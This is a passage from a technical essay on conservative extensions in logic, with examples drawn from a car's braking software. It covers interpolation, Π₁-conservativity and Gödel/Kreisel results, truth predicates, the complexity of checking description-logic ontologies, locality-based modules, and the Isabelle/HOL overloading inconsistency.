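is true by logic alone. The only symbols that α and β → φ can share are core symbols, so there is an interpolant θ in the core vocabulary. T + A₁ proves α and therefore θ. Because T + A₁ is conservative over T, T proves θ by itself. T + A₂ proves θ and β, so it proves φ. Because T + A₂ is conservative too, T proves φ.

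Only the last step used the assumption that the second component is conservative. The earlier steps show that if T + A₁ is conservative over T, then adding A₁ to T + A₂ proves nothing new in the vocabulary of T + A₂, even if the second component adds claims about the core. The first team therefore doesn't need to know what else will go into the car, as long as no other team reuses its symbols.

The argument fails for Γ-conservativity, because θ can be any formula in the core vocabulary, including one outside Γ. Let Γ contain the formulas over {d, Clear, Go}, as before, and let the first component be D and L. The second component is a log with a new symbol z and the axioms z = s and z = 6. Each component is Γ-conservative over T. The log proves only that s = 6, and no axiom of T connects s to the symbols in Γ. Together, the two components prove Clear. The interpolant is s ≥ 5 → Clear, which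 mentions s and therefore lies outside Γ, so neither check covers it.

In this example, the interpolant is the claim that one component supplies and from which the other derives a verdict. An engineer who wants to know why two components interfere could ask for this formula. *Computation and Size of Interpolants for Hybrid Modal Logics* (2026) lists explaining violations of modularity as one use of interpolants.

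Interpolants don't always exist in other settings. Ten Cate and Comer report that Craig's theorem fails if we consider only finite structures, so an engineer who ignores infinite models because a computer has finitely many states can't use this proof. Botoeva and colleagues report that joint additions of this kind are safe in the description logics EL and ALC but not in ALCH, which adds axioms of the form "every r-link is also an s-link".

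In ALCH, two components can contradict each other, as in the following example. The core requires every device to send data to some device and to draw power from some device. The first component adds that every device has a hub that it sends data to and draws power from. The second adds that every device that receives data is certified, and that no device that supplies power is certified. With both components added, a hub would have to be both certified and not certified.

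Yet neither component alone proves a new ALCH claim about sending data and drawing power. Roughly, one can follow either kind of link forever from any device, so no ALCH description using only these links can distinguish one device from another. The missing interpolant is "every device sends data to some device from which it also draws power". First-order logic can express this claim, so a check in first-order logic would have flagged the first component.

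Fortin, Konev and Wolter (2022) show in *Interpolants and Explicit Definitions in Extensions of the Description Logic EL* that most extensions of EL lack interpolation. They use single descriptions as interpolants, but joint additions require a set of axioms in the shared vocabulary. They knew of no interesting relationship between these two versions of interpolation, so their result does not show that joint additions fail in those languages.

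The proof for model-conservative extensions does not need interpolation. Every model of T has an expansion that satisfies A₁ and another that satisfies A₂. We can add the new interpretations from both to the model without conflict, because the components share only core symbols, and both expansions leave those unchanged. Each axiom stays true because its symbols keep their interpretations. This argument works in all the logics above and for finite models.

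Both arguments fail if the components share a new symbol. Suppose one team adds the axiom y = 1 and another adds y = 2. Each axiom is harmless alone, because y is new and can have any value. Together they prove 1 = 2, and from that every other statement.

The brake has the same problem, less obviously. T + D is model-conservative over T. So is T + L, because without D we can set y to 0, which makes L true whatever the sensor reads. If one team certified D, its description of the network, and another certified L, its reading of the scores, both certificates would be correct. But D and L share the new symbol y, and adding both to T is not conservative. Renaming y in one of them would restore conservativity, but L would then no longer be about the network. The engineers have to check D and L together, or check L against T + D instead of T.

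### Safe for a signature

So far the core has stayed fixed, but in practice its owners revise it. Cuenca Grau and colleagues studied this problem for ontologies that import one another. In their example, an engineer writing an ontology of research projects reuses the terms "cystic fibrosis" and "genetic disorder" from a medical ontology, which corresponds to the core. The engineer is not a medical expert and doesn't want to change what the medical terms mean.

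A small mistake can rule out situations that the core allows. Suppose an engineer wants to say that every project with a focus on cystic fibrosis also has a focus on genetic disorder, but writes an axiom that covers everything with no focus other than cystic fibrosis. This includes things with no focus at all, so the axiom forces everything to have a focus. Another axiom makes everything with a focus a project, so diseases become projects too. A third says that no project is both a genetic disorder and cystic fibrosis. Since the medical ontology implies that cystic fibrosis is a genetic disorder, the combined ontology implies that cystic fibrosis does not exist. The combined ontology is still consistent, so a consistency check would not find the mistake.

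Without the faulty axiom, the combination is a conservative extension of the medical ontology. Any model of the medical ontology can be extended by specifying that there are no projects and that nothing has a focus. This makes all the remaining project axioms true without changing how the medical terms are interpreted.

This recipe works whatever the medical ontology says about the two terms. Cuenca Grau and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. An ontology is safe for a signature S (a set of symbols) if adding it to *any* ontology with which it shares only symbols from S gives a conservative extension of that ontology. The guarantee then still holds if the medical experts revise their ontology or the engineer switches to a different one.

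The definition covers infinitely many possible ontologies, but there is no need to check each one. It is enough that every interpretation of the symbols in S, with no axioms to restrict it, has an expansion that satisfies the module. Botoeva and colleagues show that this condition is also necessary for the model version of safety. *Real Time Reasoning in OWL2 for GDPR Compliance* (2020), a paper on automated checks against European privacy law, describes the condition informally by saying that the module does not constrain the symbols of the signature in any way.

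In the braking example, D is safe for {s} if we keep arithmetic fixed, because y can equal N(s) whatever s is. Engineers can rewrite the rest of the core without invalidating the certificate for D, as long as the new core doesn't use y.

D and L together are not safe for {s, Clear}, because the interpretation with s = 6 and Clear false cannot be expanded to a model of both. They are conservative only over a core that already proves s ≥ 5 → Clear, and no rewording of L can avoid this kind of dependence on the core. A module that is safe for {s, Clear} proves nothing about s and Clear beyond what logic and arithmetic already prove, so the car can never use it to infer from a sensor reading that the road is clear.

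## Claims that something never happens

Safety claims about software are often Π₁ sentences. For example, "the brake's program never writes outside its own memory" means that for every number n, the program does not do so in its first n steps. A computer can check any single n by running the program for n steps, and if the program takes input, n can encode that too. A certificate of Π₁-conservativity would cover every claim of this kind.

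From here on, let T be a consistent theory about software that contains Peano arithmetic (PA) and whose axioms a computer can list. PA consists of the usual axioms for addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for each property that the language of arithmetic can express. Each induction axiom is the statement that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

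T can reproduce any finite computation, so it proves every true Σ₁ sentence. Joosten (2016), in *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic*, justifies comparing theories by their Π₁ theorems on the grounds that all true theories prove the same Σ₁ sentences.

Because T is consistent, it proves no false Π₁ sentence. Suppose T proved that a program never writes outside its memory, but the program did so at step 5,000. T could also prove that this happens, by going through the 5,000 steps, so T would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to every consistent extension of T, conservative or not, so consistency is enough to rule out false "never" claims about programs alone. But we still need to know that the extension is consistent. Π₁-conservativity guarantees this, because an inconsistent extension would prove 0 = 1, which is a Π₁ sentence, and T would then have to prove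 it too.

### A true axiom that fails and a false one that passes

Kurt Gödel showed how to encode proofs as numbers, so that a computer can check whether a given number encodes a proof from T. Let Con(T) be the sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from T". Con(T) is a "never" claim about software, because it means a program searching for a contradiction in T never finds one.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove the Π₁ sentence Con(T). Adding Con(T) to T is therefore not Π₁-conservative, even though T is consistent and Con(T) is therefore true.

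Adding Con(T) can still leave T's Σ₁ theorems unchanged. Kogure and Kurahashi report that Craig Smoryński proved this happens exactly when every Σ₁ sentence that T proves is true. For one direction, suppose T proves only true Σ₁ sentences and T + Con(T) proves a Σ₁ sentence σ. Then T proves "T is inconsistent or σ", which is also Σ₁ and therefore true. Since T is consistent, σ is true. T therefore already proves σ, because it proves every true Σ₁ sentence.

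The negation, ¬Con(T), is the sentence "T is inconsistent" from Kreisel's theorem, which adds no new Π₁ theorems. To see why, suppose T + ¬Con(T) proves a Π₁ sentence π. The proof that T already proves π has four steps:

1. If ¬Con(T) implies π, then ¬π implies Con(T). So T + ¬π proves Con(T).
2. ¬π is a Σ₁ sentence. T can prove about itself that it proves every true Σ₁ sentence of this kind, so T + ¬π proves "T proves ¬π".
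3. Now reason inside T + ¬π. If T + ¬π were inconsistent, T would prove π. By step 2 it also proves ¬π, so T would be inconsistent, which contradicts step 1. So T + ¬π proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So T + ¬π is inconsistent, which means that T proves π.

Hájek's *Partial conservativity revisited* (1987) traces the first non-trivial example of partial conservativity to Kreisel's *On weak completeness of intuitionistic predicate logic* (1962). Kogure and Kurahashi describe Kreisel's theorem as a strengthening of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved Con(T), then T + ¬Con(T) would prove 0 = 1, and by Kreisel's theorem T would prove it too.

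Although ¬Con(T) is false, adding it to T cannot lead to a false "never" claim, but it can lead to false claims of other kinds. Suppose the car's software searches for a contradiction in T and returns control to the driver when the search ends. T + ¬Con(T) proves that the driver gets control back, but the search never ends, so the driver never gets it back.

Testing the axiom against several cores might not reveal that it is false. *On Guaspari's problem about partially conservative sentences* (2019) proves that for any finite collection of consistent theories that contain PA and whose axioms a computer can list, there is a Σ₁ sentence that none of the theories proves and that is Π₁-conservative over all of them. Such a sentence is false, because the theories prove every true Σ₁ sentence.

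### Rebuilding the larger theory inside the core

An interpretation of a theory S in T translates the symbols of S into formulas of T, and specifies which of T's objects stand for the objects of S, so that every axiom of S becomes a theorem of T. For example, one can interpret a theory of the integers in PA by letting the even numbers stand for 0, 1, 2, ... and the odd numbers for −1, −2, −3, .... Addition then becomes a more complicated operation, but PA can define it. If S were inconsistent, the translation would turn its contradiction into one in T, so mathematicians use interpretations to show that S is consistent if T is.

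For theories that contain PA, interpretability turns out to be the same thing as Π₁-conservativity. Let S and T be two consistent theories in the language of arithmetic that contain PA and whose axioms a computer can list. Then these four conditions are equivalent:

- S is Π₁-conservative over T.
- S is interpretable in T.
- For each k, T proves that the first k axioms of S are consistent.
- Every model of T has an end-extension that is a model of S. (An end-extension adds new elements only above all the old ones.)

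Blanck (2017), in *Contributions to the Metamathematics of Arithmetic*, traces the link between interpretability and finite sets of axioms to Solomon Feferman and Steven Orey around 1960, and credits Hájek (1971), in *On interpretability in set theories*, with making it fully explicit. According to Blanck, Per Lindström and Guaspari, in *Partially conservative extensions of arithmetic*, independently added Π₁-conservativity in 1979, and Guaspari also proved the equivalence with end-extensions.

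The link between Π₁-conservativity and finite sets of axioms rests on Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 theorem that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. The same holds for every extension of PA in the same language, so S proves that its first k axioms are consistent. That is a Π₁ sentence, so if S is Π₁-conservative over T, T proves it too. Conversely, suppose T proves the consistency of each finite set of S's axioms, and S proves a Π₁ sentence π. Then for some finite set of S's axioms, T proves that if π had a counterexample, the set would prove both π and ¬π. Since T also proves that this set is consistent, T proves π.

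An end-extension, unlike an expansion, can add new elements to a model, but only above the existing ones. If a "never" claim is false in a model of T, some element is a counterexample, and it remains one in any end-extension. If one of those end-extensions is a model of S, then S cannot prove the claim. For example, in a model of T + ¬Con(T), the counterexample to Con(T) is a non-standard element that satisfies the formula for "is a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

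The equivalence fails for theories with finitely many axioms, which may well include an engineer's core. A consistent theory of this kind cannot prove the consistency of all its finite parts, because the whole theory is one of them. Hájek's 1987 paper gives the example of ACA₀, a finitely axiomatised theory of numbers and sets of numbers that is a conservative extension of PA. There is a Π₁ sentence φ such that both ACA₀ + φ and ACA₀ + ¬φ are interpretable in ACA₀, so ACA₀ proves neither φ nor ¬φ. Adding φ is not Π₁-conservative, because φ is itself a new Π₁ theorem. Conversely, some sentences are Π₁-conservative over ACA₀ but not interpretable in it. An engineer who offers an interpretation as evidence of Π₁-conservativity must first check that the equivalence holds for the core.

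### How hard the test is

Π₁-conservativity means that *for every* proof of a Π₁ sentence from the larger theory, *there is* a proof of the same sentence from T. Hájek shows that deciding which sentences are Π₁-conservative over T is as hard as any problem of this "for every ... there is" form. One such problem is deciding whether a program halts on every possible input, which no algorithm can do.

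This also means that a checker that accepts certificates only for sentences that are Π₁-conservative over T must miss some of those sentences. A computer could list all the certified sentences by trying every possible certificate, but no computer can list exactly the Π₁-conservative sentences. Hájek's 1971 paper shows how to find a missed sentence for ZF, a standard theory of sets, under an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. Given any program that lists only sentences consistent with ZF, Hájek constructs a sentence that is interpretable in ZF but never listed by the program. The four-way equivalence has a counterpart for ZF, so this sentence is also Π₁-conservative over ZF.

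Failures can be just as hard to certify. Showing that an extension fails requires a Π₁ sentence that the extension proves and T does not. A program can check the proof from the extension, but no general method can confirm that T has no proof of the sentence.

These results concern methods that have to work for every sentence. A particular extension can still be easy to certify, as T + D was in the braking example.

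### A component that vouches for the core

Suppose a component comes with the assurance that whatever the core proves is true. A designer might want this for a monitor that allows any action the core has proved safe. One can write the assurance as a list of axioms, one for each sentence φ:

If T proves φ, then φ.

Logicians call this a reflection principle. When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T proves that 0 and 1 are different, T together with this axiom proves that T does not prove 0 = 1. That statement is Con(T), so the component fails the Π₁ test.

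If the component asserts only that the core's Π₁ theorems are true, it adds exactly Con(T). If T proved a Π₁ sentence that has a counterexample, T would also prove that the counterexample exists, so T would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in T, so T + Con(T) proves the reflection axiom for every Π₁ sentence. Anyone who relies on T's proofs presumably believes Con(T) already, so failing the test is little reason to distrust this component.

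By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ, so adding this sentence to T is conservative only in that case. To see why, suppose T proves the sentence. Then T + ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ, and so proves that T + ¬φ is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

Limiting the size of the proofs removes the problem. For any fixed n and φ, T proves "if φ has a proof from T with a code number below n, then φ". Either such a proof exists, so T proves φ, or none exists, and T can prove this by checking the finitely many candidates. A monitor that accepts only proofs below some fixed size therefore adds nothing to what the core can prove.

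PA also comes close to proving its own consistency, since it proves the consistency of each of its finite parts. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a proof of "for every n, F(n)" compact if the proofs of all the individual cases fit into one finite part of PA. Mostowski's argument is not compact, because proving the consistency of larger parts of PA takes stronger axioms. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, Artemov (2025) also argues that the formula Con(PA) is stronger than the consistency of PA. If so, Gödel's theorem limits PA's ability to establish its own consistency less than people usually assume. The component's test result would still not change, because the test compares provable formulas, and PA does not prove Con(PA).

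### Truth predicates

To write the assurance as a single axiom, one needs a predicate Tr(x) meaning "x encodes a true sentence of arithmetic". Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines this predicate, so Tr must be a new symbol with its own axioms. The usual axioms follow the way we build sentences:

- An equation is true exactly when its two sides have the same value.
- "Not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true.
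- "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ are both true.
- "For all x, φ(x)" is true exactly when φ(n) is true for every number n.

The rules for "or" and "there is" are similar. Logicians call such axioms compositional, and write CT⁻ for PA with these axioms added. The minus sign means that induction still covers only properties expressible without Tr.

CT⁻ is a conservative extension of PA, not merely a Π₁-conservative one, by a theorem that Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan published in 1981. The difficulty was that a non-standard model of PA contains elements that encode "sentences" of non-standard length, and Tr must apply to these too. They proved that one can interpret Tr in every countable, recursively saturated model of PA. Roughly, a model is recursively saturated if, whenever a computer can list a set of conditions and every finite subset of them is met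 by some element, a single element meets them all.

Suppose PA does not prove a sentence φ. Then φ is false in some countable model of PA. By a standard theorem, we can enlarge this model to a countable recursively saturated one without changing the truth of any arithmetical sentence. The 1981 theorem then gives an interpretation of Tr that makes the enlarged model a model of CT⁻. Since φ is false in this model, CT⁻ does not prove φ.

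The enlargement is necessary because CT⁻ is not model-conservative over PA. Lachlan proved that a non-standard model with such an interpretation of Tr must be recursively saturated, and not every non-standard model is. *Disjunctions with stopping conditions* (2018), which gives a new proof of this result, notes that the original had a reputation for being hard to follow. It also mentions that some recursively saturated models, all of them uncountable, have no suitable interpretation.

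There are now simpler proofs that CT⁻ is conservative. *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018) describes one by Ali Enayat and Albert Visser that uses basic model theory. Leigh's *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) gives one that analyzes formal proofs instead of models. Both proofs work for any theory with enough arithmetic to encode formulas, not just PA, so the result could apply to a much weaker core.

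The result depends heavily on the choice of axioms. For example, CT⁻ proves that "φ or ψ" is true exactly when at least one of φ and ψ is, and it can do the same for any other fixed number of sentences. *Satisfaction classes with approximate disjunctive correctness* (2023) recalls that the theory becomes non-conservative when we add disjunctive correctness, a single axiom that covers disjunctions of every length.

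Allowing induction for properties that involve Tr also makes the theory non-conservative. The theory can then prove that the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of logic preserve truth, so by induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof from PA is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, PA does not prove it, which is Con(PA). Without induction for Tr, CT⁻ can prove that the conclusion of any particular proof is true, but not that this holds for all proofs.

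### Whether truth should be conservative

Philosophers disagree about what these results imply for deflationism, the view that truth has no nature of its own and that "true" is only a device for endorsing many sentences at once, as in "everything the core proves is true".

Stewart Shapiro (1998) and Jeffrey Ketland (1999) argued that if truth has as little substance as deflationists claim, adding it to PA should prove nothing new about numbers. But they also expected a good theory of truth to show that all the theorems of PA are true, and any theory that does so proves Con(PA). On their argument, a deflationist's theory of truth cannot be both conservative and adequate.

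*Deflating the conservativeness argument* (Field 1999) defends deflationism. Field accepted that truth axioms with full induction prove new arithmetical theorems, but attributed the extra strength to induction. Field argued that we accept induction for properties involving truth because we believe that induction on the natural numbers holds for any property we can express. On this view, the truth axioms by themselves are conservative, as deflationism requires.

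Field's reply seems right about where the new theorems come from, since the two theories have the same compositional axioms and differ only in their induction axioms. It is harder to settle whether deflationists may treat these two kinds of axiom separately. Someone who explains "true" as a device for endorsing all of PA's theorems presumably wants to use it to reason about all of them, and CT⁻ is too weak for that.

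If the core's axioms include induction for "every property", its owners have to decide whether this covers properties that use a component's new symbols. For the truth predicate, the certificate should record their decision, because it determines whether the extension is conservative. For a definition such as D, the decision makes no difference, because replacing y by N(s) turns each new induction axiom into one that the core already has.

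## What a checkable certificate looks like

One new theorem is enough to show that an extension is not conservative. For T + D + L, the evidence has two parts: a proof of s ≥ 5 → d ≥ 20 from the extended theory, and the model of T with s = 9 and d = 5, in which that formula is false. A small program can check both. It takes more to show that an extension is conservative, because every old formula that the larger theory proves must already have a proof in the core. There are infinitely many such formulas, so a certificate has to contain an argument that covers all of them instead of a list of proofs.

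### What a general test costs

For many description logics, an algorithm can decide whether one ontology is a conservative extension of another. Botoeva and colleagues explain that in ALC, the larger ontology is conservative exactly when every object in every model of the smaller one matches some object in some model of the larger one. Two objects match if they have the same properties in the smaller ontology's vocabulary and every link in that vocabulary from either object has a counterpart from the other that leads to a matching object.

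The algorithm builds two automata, which are simple machines that move through a structure along its links. One accepts the models of the smaller ontology, and the other accepts whatever looks like part of a model of the larger one. The extension is not conservative if the first automaton accepts some structure that the second rejects, and a standard test can determine whether such a structure exists.

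The second automaton guesses, for each object, which descriptions in the larger ontology apply to it. With n descriptions there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the final test takes time exponential in the size of the automaton, so the whole procedure takes doubly exponential time. For EL, which has no "not" or "or", the automaton can handle one description at a time, so the procedure takes only singly exponential time.

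| Language of the ontologies | Time to decide conservativity, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| EL, with only non-circular definitions and requirements for single names | polynomial |
| EL | exponential |
| EL with links that can be followed backwards | doubly exponential |
| ALC | doubly exponential |
| ALC with counting and backward links (ALCQI) | doubly exponential |
| ALC with names for individual objects (ALCO) | triply exponential |
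| ALC with all three additions (ALCQIO) | no algorithm exists |

Jung and colleagues proved the result for EL with backward links. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2021) proves the one for ALCO and describes it as unexpected. The paper's algorithm decides a slightly stricter version, in which claims may also use fresh property names, but its lower bound applies to the ordinary version too.

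These functions grow very fast. For n = 3, 2ⁿ is 8, the doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) is 256, and 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) has 78 digits.

Refuting conservativity can also take a lot of computation, because the smallest new claim can be enormous. In one of the survey's examples, objects have two kinds of links, r and s. The new symbols form a binary counter, which is 0 at every A. If an object has an r-link and an s-link to objects with count k, its own count is k + 1. An object is a B if every digit of its count is 1.

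With five digits, the counter reaches its maximum after 31 steps. The extension then implies that the root of any complete binary tree with 31 levels of links and an A at the end of every branch is a B. This claim uses only old symbols, but every branch must be written out in EL, so A occurs more than two billion times. A few axioms in the smaller ontology ensure that much shorter claims of this kind are not new. In general, the smallest new claim can be doubly exponential in size for EL and triply exponential for ALC.

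Real ontologies are often much easier to check. SNOMED CT, a healthcare ontology with more than 300,000 names for medical concepts, belongs roughly to the first row of the table. For ontologies of that kind, if there are any new claims, at least one has a single old name on one side. The tool CEX uses this to report a finite list of affected names, even though the set of new claims is infinite.

As with EL, no algorithm can decide the model-theoretic version for ALC. Botoeva and colleagues give a short proof that uses a puzzle about square tiles with coloured edges. The puzzle is to determine whether copies of a finite set of tile types can fill an endless grid, starting from one corner, so that touching edges always match. No algorithm can do this for every set of tiles.

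The smaller ontology in the proof requires every point to carry exactly one tile, to have neighbours to the right and above, and to match both. The larger one uses new symbols to require that the points fail somewhere to form a proper grid, for instance because going right and then up leads to a different point than going up and then right. If the tiles can fill the grid, that grid is a model of the smaller ontology that can't be expanded to a model of the larger one. If they can't, every model of the smaller ontology has a fault somewhere, and the new symbols can mark it. So an algorithm for model-conservativity would also solve the tiling puzzle.

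An engineer needs evidence about one particular extension, not a test that works for every extension. This evidence can take several forms, which differ in what the checker has to do.

### Definitions and recipes

In the simplest case, the extension consists entirely of definitions. The checker confirms that each new axiom has the form "new symbol = expression", that each symbol has only one definition, and that the expression uses only symbols from the core or from earlier definitions. These checks require only the text of the axioms. D passes because N(s) is an expression in ordinary arithmetic.

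Some definitions describe the new object without giving an expression for it, and these also require a proof that such an object exists. Suppose a designer introduces y by the axiom y × s = 1. This defines y as 1/s when s ≠ 0, but no y satisfies it when s = 0. T with this axiom added therefore proves s ≠ 0, which T did not prove before.

A recipe for expanding models can cover axioms that are not definitions. Suppose the engineers describe their network only loosely:

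0 ≤ y ≤ 8, and y ≥ 4 → s ≥ 5.

The recipe is an expression for y in the old vocabulary. The checker substitutes it into each new axiom and requires a proof in T of the resulting formula. With y = N(s), the formulas are 0 ≤ N(s) ≤ 8 and N(s) ≥ 4 → s ≥ 5, and T proves both.

The recipe y = 0 also works, and its proofs are shorter. A network that always outputs 0 would be useless, but the certificate is just as valid, because a recipe only has to satisfy the axioms and need not describe the actual network.

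Some model-conservative extensions have no recipe of this form. Suppose the core requires every car to have exactly two sensors and no two cars to share one. The component adds that exactly one of each car's sensors is a radar. Every model of the core has an expansion, because we can pick one sensor from each pair. But if nothing in the core distinguishes the two sensors, no formula can define the choice. The engineers then need a proof about models in general, which is harder to write and check than a substitution.

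### Translating proofs back into the core

Another kind of certificate is a procedure that turns any proof of an old formula in the larger theory into a proof in the core, together with an argument that the procedure always succeeds. Replacing y by N(s) is one such procedure. Replacing c by n + 1 in the battery example is another. The extension in that example is not model-conservative, so no recipe for expanding models can exist for it.

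Engineers who doubt the general argument can run the procedure on a single proof and give the output to an ordinary proof checker. If the checker accepts it, the claim follows from the core alone, whether or not the extension is conservative.

Translated proofs can become very long. Suppose a component defines y₁ = s + s, then y₂ = y₁ + y₁, and so on up to y₃₀. Fully written out, y₃₀ contains more than a billion copies of s. Neural networks also compute each layer from the one before, so their definitions could grow similarly.

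### Eliminating the new symbols

One can also eliminate the new symbols and compare what remains with the core. For T + D + L this took only a substitution, because D gave the exact value of y. Now suppose that rounding errors make the output uncertain by up to 1, so the engineers replace D with

N(s) − 1 ≤ y ≤ N(s) + 1.

Together with L, this implies that

there is a y with N(s) − 1 ≤ y ≤ N(s) + 1 such that y ≥ 4 → Clear.

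If Clear is true, y = N(s) will do. If Clear is false, y has to be below 4, which is possible exactly when N(s) − 1 < 4. That means N(s) < 5, or s < 5.5. The whole statement is therefore equivalent to

s ≥ 5.5 → Clear.

T allows s = 9 and d = 5, so it does not prove this claim, and the extension is therefore not conservative. Because the engineers have asserted less about the network, the new claim about the road is weaker than s ≥ 5 → Clear, which followed from the exact definition.

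This method is called quantifier elimination, because it removes the quantifier "there is a y". For real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, Alfred Tarski's algorithm always succeeds, though it can be very slow. If the core proves the result, the extension is conservative. Otherwise, the result is the new claim from which all the others follow.

In description logics, elimination means computing a uniform interpolant, which may not exist. For example, if an ontology states that every robot reports to some supervisor and every supervisor reports to some supervisor, then every robot starts an endless chain of reports. Without using the word "supervisor", ALC can express that the chain has at least any fixed number of links, but no finite set of ALC axioms without that word is equivalent to all of these statements together. Even in EL, when an interpolant exists, its size can be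 triply exponential in the size of the ontology.

Researchers have therefore also studied approximations that cover only claims about chains up to a fixed length. If the core proves such an approximation, the extension is Γ-conservative for a Γ that contains only those claims.

### A cheap test for ontologies

Locality, a quick test for ontologies, always interprets every new property and link as empty. If this makes all the new axioms true whatever the old symbols mean, the component is safe for the old signature, so the certificate remains valid when the core's owners revise their axioms.

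For example, suppose the core vocabulary is "Vehicle" and "Certified", and a component adds "CameraCar", "Camera" and "hasCamera". The symbol ⊥ stands for "nothing", so ⊥ ⊑ Vehicle is trivially true, and Vehicle ⊑ ⊥ means there are no vehicles.

| New axiom | With the new symbols empty | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| CameraCar ⊑ Vehicle | ⊥ ⊑ Vehicle | yes |
| Vehicle ⊓ ∃hasCamera.Camera ⊑ Certified | ⊥ ⊑ Certified | yes |
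| Vehicle ⊑ ∃hasCamera.Camera | Vehicle ⊑ ⊥ | no |

The axiom that every vehicle has a camera fails the locality test, but on its own it is harmless. We can make it true in any model by letting everything be a camera and letting the "has" relation hold between any two things. An axiom can therefore fail the test without adding a new claim.

A second version of the test fills the new symbols in this way instead of emptying them. The axiom that every vehicle has a camera passes this version. The axiom that vehicles with cameras are certified fails it, because it becomes Vehicle ⊑ Certified, though it passes the version that empties the symbols. Together the two axioms prove that every vehicle is certified, so it is important to use the same version for all the axioms.

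An ordinary reasoner can carry out the test by checking whether each simplified axiom is trivially true. A faster version checks only the grammatical form of each axiom, in time proportional to the axiom's length. Neither version uses the core, so both reject extensions that are conservative only because of what the core contains. For example, if the core already required every vehicle to be certified, the two camera axioms would be conservative over it but would still fail the test.

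Locality is also a way to extract a module, the part of an ontology that matters for a chosen vocabulary. The procedure starts with an empty module and adds any axiom that is not trivially true when every symbol outside the vocabulary and the module is treated as empty. It repeats this until no such axiom is left. For the vocabulary "Vehicle" and "Certified", the axiom that every vehicle has a camera goes in first. "Camera" and "hasCamera" are now in the module, so the axiom about certification is no longer trivially true and goes in too. The axiom about camera cars stays out.

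Without the axiom about certification, the module based on locality would still contain the axiom requiring cameras, while an exact test would give an empty module. We can therefore judge how closely locality approximates the exact test by comparing the sizes of the modules.

Botoeva and colleagues summarise several experiments of this kind. In 2013, Del Vescovo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in module size between the grammatical version and the one that uses a reasoner, so the grammatical version, which needs less computation, seems to lose very little. However, Konev and colleagues, also in 2013, computed the smallest possible modules for non-circular EL ontologies and found that locality-based ones could be much larger. In 2014, Gatens, Konev and Wolter used a more computationally demanding approximation on a wider range of ontologies and also obtained significantly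 smaller modules than the locality-based ones. An engineer can therefore rely on the result when an extension passes the locality test, but many harmless extensions will probably fail it.

### Definitions in proof assistants

Several proof assistants are based on higher-order logic (HOL), in which formulas can make claims about all functions or properties as well as all objects. Every expression in HOL has a type, such as "number" or "Boolean" (true or false). Users normally introduce new constants and types through definitional rules, and the proof assistant checks certain conditions before adding the corresponding axioms.

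To define a new type in HOL, a user selects elements of an existing type and proves that the selection contains at least one element. For example, the type of valid sensor readings could consist of the numbers from 0 to 10, and the user could prove that 0 is among them. Without this proof requirement, a user could define a type of numbers that are both below 0 and above 10. This would lead to a contradiction, because every type in HOL must have an element.

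A rule called constant specification introduces one or more constants at a time, together with a property they satisfy. The user supplies an expression, called a witness, for each constant and proves that the witnesses have the property. The witnesses show how to expand a model, as y = 0 does above.

Users can also add axioms directly, but the guarantees for definitions don't cover them. D could enter a HOL theory as a definition, but L could not, because it introduces no new symbol and restricts "Clear", which already has a meaning.

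*Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (Gengelbach, Åman Pohjola and Weber, 2021) reports that these rules always give model-conservative extensions if each constant has a single definition. But the details are easy to get wrong. An early version of the HOL system accepted constant definitions that made the theory inconsistent, according to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019).

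### How Isabelle came to accept a contradiction

The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL also allows overloading, so one constant can have different definitions for different types. For example, "+" has one definition for natural numbers and another for integers. Users can declare a constant, use it in other definitions, and define it for a particular type later. This lets users extend "+" to types that did not exist when it was declared.

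Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, give an example of definitions that Isabelle used to accept. It has three steps:

1. Declare a constant c that can have a value of any type, and leave it undefined. Its Boolean version is c_bool.
2. Define a type T whose elements are True and c_bool.
3. Define c_bool as the statement "not all elements of T are equal".

If c_bool is true, then True is the only element of T. All elements of T are then equal, so c_bool is false. If c_bool is false, T has two different elements, True and False, so c_bool is true. Either way there is a contradiction.

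The definitions are circular, because c_bool depends on T and T depends on c_bool. Isabelle checked for circular definitions but missed those that went through a type. Each step looks harmless by itself, since T has at least one element, True, and c_bool has only one definition.

In 1997 Wenzel proved that overloading was conservative, but the proof did not allow type definitions between the overloaded definitions. In 2006 Obua found that Isabelle accepted some inconsistent overloaded definitions, and argued that replacing defined symbols by their definitions must always end. Gengelbach and colleagues point out that Obua's proof sketch overlooked dependencies through types.

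Kunčar and Popescu repaired the check by tracking how constants and types depend on each other. One symbol depends on another if its definition or type contains the other. Their check requires that no two definitions apply to the same case and that no chain of dependencies goes on forever. The chain that runs from c_bool to T and back, over and over, violates the second condition. After the correction patch for Isabelle2014 that accompanied *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, Isabelle no longer accepted the example, and Popescu reported on the project's mailing list that the example also fails in Isabelle 2016.

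Obua noted that no program can confirm the second condition in every case where the chains end. Kunčar therefore restricted the form of definitions so that a program can always decide whether the chains end. Such a test can reject harmless definitions, as locality does.

Kunčar and Popescu proved that theories built from definitions are consistent if they meet these conditions. They later proved that such theories are also conservative over HOL's basic axioms, by translating statements back into the basic language. For example, the translation turns "every valid reading has property P" into "every number from 0 to 10 has property P".

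### What a new definition leaves unchanged

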